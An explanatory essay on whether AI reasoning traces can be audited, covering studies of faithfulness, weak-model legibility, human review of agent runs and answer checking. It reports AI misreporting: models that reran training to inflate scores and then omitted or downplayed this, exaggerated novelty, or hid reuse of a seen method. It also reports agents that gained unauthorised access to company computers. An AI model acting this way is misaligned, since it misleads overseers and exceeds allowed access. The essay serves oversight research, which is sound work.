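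| Reasoning in the training examples | Accuracy of the trained models | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 traces | Highest for three of the four models | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1 traces | In between | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | In between | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct traces from a program | Lowest | 4.84 | 2.31 |

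The most useful traces for training were the hardest to follow, and the least useful were the easiest. This doesn't show that readability itself lowers accuracy, because the full traces were also wordier, and summarising them removed content a model could have learned from. A fairer test would compare clear and unclear versions with the same length and content. The ratings also measure how easy the text felt to read, not whether people could find a mistake in it.

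Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the cost more directly in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. Their method cuts off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each partial version to three other models, which continue it to an answer. The first model earns a point each time another model reaches the same answer, up to nine points. To measure faithfulness, the researchers added a user's suggestion to the question and counted how often a model that changed its answer gave the suggestion as the reason.

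The table shows the average change from the original model, in percentage points, for two models on four sets of reasoning problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Suggestions acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other models only | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Correct answers only | +2.9 | −1.8 |
| Agreement, then correct answers | +1.6 | +2.5 |

Combining both goals in a single reward made both measures worse on average. Rewarding agreement first and then training the model separately on the final answers improved both.

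The improvement in faithfulness still involves a tradeoff, because a developer could have put the same effort into correct answers alone. Compared with that option, the combined method lowers accuracy by 1.3 points and raises the rate of acknowledged suggestions by 4.3 points. The reasoning also became shorter, so clearer reasoning doesn't have to be slower. The accuracy loss is small compared with the 100 to 1,000 times more computing power that sparse networks need, and is closer to the monitorability tax or the few points that a strict concept bottleneck lost on a common-sense test.

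However, the agreement reward would be the same for both runs of the bridge system. In the run that followed the old note, the written calculation would lead other models to refuse the truck too, so the system would receive the full reward for an argument it hadn't used.

### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

If people can't read everything a strong model writes, a weaker and more trusted model might check it for them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weak models can use a stronger model's reasoning. They collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two small models opening portions of each trace, in different lengths, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The average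 of this success rate over all lengths is the trace's *transfer utility*. For example, if a small model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after all of it, the transfer utility is 50%.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 on transfer utility, and Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. This is weak evidence that more accurate models are harder to follow, because Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, came first and third. The rank correlation across the 12 models is only about −0.17, and it becomes slightly positive without the two GPT-OSS models.

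Length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68. Small models got more help from long traces, which spell out steps that a capable reader could skip. This may be why R1's traces ranked high here even though the people in Bhambri's study found them the hardest to follow. A developer who makes traces easier for people to read could therefore make them less useful to weak models.

In another experiment, small models judged whether a trace was correct. On maths, their warnings were more reliable when the trace came from a model with higher transfer utility. On logic puzzles, higher transfer utility meant fewer false alarms but no more errors caught. On science questions, it made no difference once the researchers controlled for trace length. A weak model can redo a line of arithmetic, but it needs a source to check a chemistry fact it never learned.

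### Whether people can audit a long trace

*SearchAuditor* (2026) gives the average length of a failed run by an AI search agent as 65,100 tokens, including 49,100 tokens of results from tools and 15,300 of reasoning. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, reading one run takes

65,100 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 203 minutes,

or nearly three and a half hours. The reasoning alone takes about 48 minutes. Both speeds are assumptions, and checking claims takes longer than reading them. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote while solving Navier–Stokes would take one person about 3,400 working years.

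A good trace should spare people most of this reading. For the bridge, an auditor needs to read one page from each of three documents and do one multiplication. But someone or something has to choose those pages, and may leave out the old note.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps people find errors. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them wrong. They saw the agent's actions and screenshots for every answer. For four of the answers, they also saw a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

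| | Actions and screenshots | With checklist and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. People caught barely half of the wrong answers with either display. The checklist helped them work faster but made them more confident when they were wrong. One likely reason is that it repeated the agent's mistakes, showing a green tick if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

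In an earlier study by the same team, people often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". In another study, people used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. In a full trace, an estimate like that would have to be labeled as an assumption.

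Other studies of displays have had similar results. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, showed 18 people reasoning traces as plain text and as two kinds of diagram. The diagrams helped people summarise the model's strategy, but didn't make them significantly faster or better at judging whether the answer was right. The questions were easy, though, and 17 of the 18 judged correctly even with plain text. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface that helped eight people find some facts about an agent's run roughly a minute faster. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users a faulty chain of thought to diagnose, and four reported that they couldn't trace its premises to its conclusions. These studies are too small to rule out a modest improvement in catching errors, but so far better displays have mainly helped people find and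 understand information.

Leaving all the error-checking to another model doesn't yet solve the problem. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which draws on 2,790 agent runs in which people marked the errors, reports that models are unreliable at finding the errors in a full run. A model may mistake harmless exploration for an error, or miss an early unsupported claim that the rest of the run depends on.

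Human auditors may get worse at their job the longer they use AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent erodes the skills that oversight requires, because people practise the task less and tire of approving each step. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the observation that operators of a highly automated system are least prepared to take over when they are most needed. Their remedies include rotating overseers and making people stop and think at important moments. They don't consider reviewing only the answers a safe alternative, since it also misses errors.

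### When answers are hard to check

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training language models, and each could use 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

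The models' own write-ups made their work look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If a method has no effect and its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run gains nothing on average, but the best of ten gains about 1.5 points. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

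Epoch's researchers could have exposed the lucky scores by rerunning the methods, which takes a lot of processor time. The transcripts showed what the models had done and that they knew it would inflate the results. The written reasoning therefore reduced the processor time needed to check the answer, even though nobody had shown that it was a complete account of how the models worked.

Some claims can't be checked from the result. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human researchers' method, which it had probably seen in training. It didn't mention this, but the record of its work shows it searching the code for the method's name. Rerunning the experiment would confirm the score without revealing that the idea wasn't new.

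Open-ended research often has no answer key either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the people who had written the original papers graded agents' work on two unpublished research questions. Few organisations could find such well-informed judges for every result.

Researchers can make checking easier by planning for it. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents did much of the work, but their output had to pass fixed checks before entering the results. The team registered each experiment in advance, tested every analysis script on cases with known outcomes, and had a program compare every reported number with the logged data. The checks caught two errors, including a draft that an agent had shortened without telling anyone. This is good evidence for the sceptics' approach, although the checks covered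 the experiments and numbers better than the choice of question or the interpretation. They also depended on logs, so even this approach required tracing each number to its source.

### When people need the reasons

Sometimes the harm lies in what an AI system did, and no answer is in dispute. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't sacrifice "scrutability" to make AI more capable. They begin with incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

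Investigators of such an incident need to know why it happened. An agent may have misread its instructions, obeyed a command that someone planted on a web page, or pursued a goal it learned in training, and each cause needs a different fix. Whether an action was lawful can also depend on the reason for it. A lender can legally refuse a loan because of the applicant's income but not because of their race, and the refusal letter could be the same in both cases.

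Government lawyers have a similar problem when they judge whether an AI-assisted operation is legal. According to a Lawfare discussion of legal scholar Ashley Deeks's work, they will struggle to trace the data used to train national security systems, especially when contractors do the training. Secrecy makes it harder for Congress to check the lawyers' work.

Holding developers responsible for damage whatever the cause, as the law often does for defective products, would compensate victims and encourage care without traceable reasoning. But it wouldn't tell an engineer what to fix or help a rejected applicant prove discrimination. A more serious problem for traceability is that readable reasoning can mislead an investigator if it leaves out the real cause. Accountability therefore requires evidence of what influenced the output as well as a good explanation, and someone has to preserve that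 evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws make developers report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep.

### Where checking the answer is enough

Checking the answer is enough when the check is practical, covers everything the user cares about and happens before any serious harm. How well checking works varies by task.

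| Task | What checking the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Program with tests | It passes the tests | How it behaves in cases the tests don't cover |
| Load limit for one truck | The documents support the decision | What the system will do with the next truck |
| Research result | The effect appears again when someone repeats the experiment | Where the idea came from |
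| Loan decision | The applicant meets or fails the written criteria | Whether an unlawful reason decided it |
| Agent's action on a live system | What changed, often after the damage | Why the agent did it |

The first three tasks usually don't require a trace of the system's reasoning, as long as someone checks every result, but the last two usually do.

When checking every answer takes too much work, an organisation can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a system that was wrong 1% of the time would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For many low-stakes uses, sampling is an easier safeguard than a trace. But the sample could easily miss a fault that affects only one bridge, and it provides little evidence about new kinds of question.

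For the cases in between, the most useful evidence would be a large trial of what traces add to checking. Researchers could give reviewers the same mix of right and wrong answers and randomly assign them to see the answer alone, the answer with its source documents, the full transcript, or a short trace with links to what supports it. Some wrong answers should come with convincing reasoning. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes related experiments that vary when an agent stops for approval and what it shows, and measure error detection, understanding, approval quality and the burden of interruptions.

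Such a trial should count the errors caught per hour as well as the share caught. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong. Reviewers who see only the answer take 4 minutes per answer and catch 54% of the errors, while those with a trace take 8 minutes and catch 80%. In an hour, a reviewer without traces checks 15 answers and catches 0.81 errors on average, and a reviewer with traces checks 7.5 and catches 0.6. An organisation with more answers than it can review would therefore do better without traces, but a hospital that has to review every answer, and where one missed error could be fatal, would do better with them.

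The trial would also show whether legibility scores predict anything useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report how legible their models' reasoning is on a common scale from 0 to 4. A language model would assign the scores after being calibrated against human ratings. Developers now define legibility in different ways, so a common score would make their models easier to compare. But people in the browsing study found the agent's steps reasonable and still accepted wrong answers. Before anyone relies on the score, researchers should test whether reviewers catch more errors in reasoning that scores 4 than in reasoning that scores 2.
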